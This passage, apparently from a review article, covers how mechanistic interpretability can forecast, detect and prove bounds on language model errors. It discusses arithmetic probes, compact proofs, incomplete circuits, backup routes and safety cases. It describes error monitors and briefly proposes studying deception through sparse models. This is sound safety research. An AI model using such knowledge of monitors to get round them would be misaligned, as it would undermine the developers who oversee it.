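This is good evidence that knowledge of a mechanism remains useful on unfamiliar inputs. However, the method has to run the model on each new input and then again for every familiar input it uses, so it doesn't forecast errors from the mechanism alone. A developer could still apply it before release to many questions whose answers nobody has checked. This would save little work for addition, because a calculator can easily supply the right answers.

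Other forecasting methods take less computation. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) predicts failures from how unexpected each input token is to the model. The method needs neither the model's answer nor its internal activity, and it beat standard alternatives on five datasets of difficult language, including idioms and figures of speech. It was not designed for arithmetic, but a forecast based on a mechanism ought to do better than one based on unusual wording.

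### Detecting errors during use

If a developer can't predict an error before release, a monitor might still catch it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, as it added three-digit numbers. One probe read the hundreds digit that the model was about to write, and another read the correct digit. Both were right more than 90 per cent of the time in the later layers. A detector built from the two probes reported an error when they disagreed.

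Probes could often read the correct digit even when the model wrote a different one. Sun and colleagues argue that the probes weren't doing the addition themselves, since they could read the digits of both numbers in layer 5 but could read the correct answer only in much later layers. They conclude that the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model doesn't always use.

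Several kinds of detector identified wrong answers with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Detectors trained on bare sums also worked on the steps of word problems, with about 85 per cent accuracy, as long as the model wrote each step as an equation in a fixed format. This suggests that a detector can work outside the setting it was trained in.

These accuracies come from tests in which about half the answers were wrong. In practice, wrong answers may be much rarer. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 sums wrong, and a detector is 90 per cent accurate on both right and wrong answers. It would flag 18 of the wrong answers but also 98 of the right ones, so only about one flagged answer in six would be wrong.

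Detecting an error doesn't guarantee that the model will correct it. On the word problems, the best detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo each flagged step. The most successful wording fixed about 21 of the errors (11.8 per cent) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Running the flagged equations through a calculator would have fixed all 178.

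### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

A proof could cover inputs that nobody has tested. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, explored this with a one-layer network that has a single attention head and no MLP. The network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Its head copies the numbers it attends to and gives larger numbers more weight, with each increase of 1 multiplying the weight by about 3.4.

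This suggests that inputs are risky when the largest number is close to the others. If the numbers are 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets only about 53 per cent of the total weight, or 3.4 for every 3 that the 39s get together. If they are 40, 10, 10 and 10, the 40 gets almost all of the weight.

The researchers used the mechanism to prove lower limits on accuracy. They trained 151 copies of the network from different random starting points and applied 102 proof strategies to each. The table gives average results for three types of proof.

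| Method | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the network's basic structure | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the detailed mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Running all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy. The second method needs about 4 million times fewer operations, but its guarantee allows almost 60 times as many errors as the network makes. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second but guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy.

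The guarantees become weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the mechanism doesn't explain. Every part of the network deviates slightly from the simple description. In practice, most of these deviations don't add up, but Gross and colleagues don't know why, so they have to allow for the possibility that they do. The problem gets worse as more parts follow one another, and Gross and colleagues see it as a major obstacle to using such proofs on larger models.

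These proofs separate inputs on which the network is certainly right from those on which it might be wrong, so a developer could concentrate testing on the second group. A guarantee about average accuracy does not identify which of those inputs will fail. The proofs also measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this purpose, because a more faithful account of the mechanism leads to a tighter guarantee.

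### Circuits that leave out the errors

Researchers usually look for the parts of a model that produce right answers, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. The circuit they find may leave out the parts that cause mistakes.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this on several tasks in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). In the task they studied most closely, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence that mentions two people, repeats one of the names, and ends with words like "gave a bone to". The model should continue with the other name, and it gets this wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

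Zhang and colleagues compared four circuits for a task whose answer is a name. Researchers had traced one by hand and found the other three by automatic methods. When the model was right, the circuits gave the same answer 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, they reproduced its mistake only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of the time, and otherwise gave the correct name. A forecaster who relied on these circuits would have expected the model to succeed in most of the cases where it failed. The researchers also tested subtraction, but left out addition because the test set contained only seven errors.

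This may be partly because mistakes tend to occur when two answers have similar scores, so leaving out even a small influence changes the result. Comparing right and wrong answers with equally close scores reduced the difference in several tasks, but it remained in the task with the names.

The missing parts can be found, at least in this case. Zhang and colleagues searched the attention heads that the hand-traced circuit had left out, and made 63 additions by restoring the output of some of these heads at particular positions. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Circuits with random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors.

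Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. In 107 of 137 cases, the circuit returned to the correct name when the restored heads received information about "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone". The object doesn't affect who receives it, so someone who knew only the original circuit would have had no reason to vary the object.

The extended circuit worked on new prompts, which makes it more useful for forecasting than an explanation of past mistakes. But the researchers needed a collection of known errors to find it. If a model almost never made mistakes, they would first have to find enough errors by other means.

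A forecast based on an incomplete circuit can still succeed if it makes a limited claim. The bracket circuit can show that long lists are a problem without accounting for every wrong bracket, but it can't show that a list is safe.

### Backup routes and changes in the mechanism

A model may also have several routes to the same answer. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads copy the right name only when researchers switch off the heads that normally do this. A weakness in one route might therefore cause no errors, and a forecaster who knew only that route would wrongly predict them. Something similar happens with carries, where Mistral and Gemma do better than the strict lookahead rule allows.

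Backup routes are a more serious problem for experiments that damage a model than for forecasts. When a forecaster tests a prediction by giving the intact model a new input, every backup route is available, so if the model fails, none of them was good enough to prevent the error.

Mechanisms that change are harder to deal with. Shintani's small network failed almost completely when familiar numbers appeared in a longer layout, before carrying became relevant, so a forecast based on the carry would have missed the failure. Huang and colleagues' method can show that a variable no longer controls the output as expected, but it can't identify what the model is doing instead.

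Further training can also change the mechanism, as it did when Quirke and colleagues taught their addition networks to subtract. Developers often keep training a model after its first version is complete, so they would have to repeat the tests on the version they intend to release.

### Cost and use in release decisions

Gao and colleagues needed roughly a day of a researcher's work for each circuit they examined closely. These were simple circuits in small, sparse models built to be easy to trace. Such models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time in sparse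 models, but not in dense ones.

AI systems could do some of the work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that AI agents can propose useful explanations of a circuit once researchers have located it. They were less reliable at testing these explanations, often because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run properly. This seriously limits their use in forecasting, because an untested explanation is a weak basis for predicting errors.

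However, a forecast may not require a complete explanation. To predict the effect of "@@", Gurnee and colleagues needed to know where certain heads attend, but not everything those heads compute. Because long lists also caused errors in dense models, researchers could look for weaknesses in a small, sparse model and test the same inputs on a larger one.

Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They think this could contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Successful forecasts would strengthen the case by showing that the developer's account of the model holds for inputs the developer didn't use to form it.

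For addition, a developer could run a small trial of this kind by comparing 200 sums like 149 + 249 with 200 like 150 + 240. The developer would first estimate the noise in the model's carry signal from a separate set of sums, then write down the predictions. If the noise level were 0.05, the developer would predict about 69 wrong first digits in the first group and 5 in the second. A tester who only looks for columns that add up to 9 would expect more errors in the second group, so the result would show whether knowing the mechanism improved the forecast.
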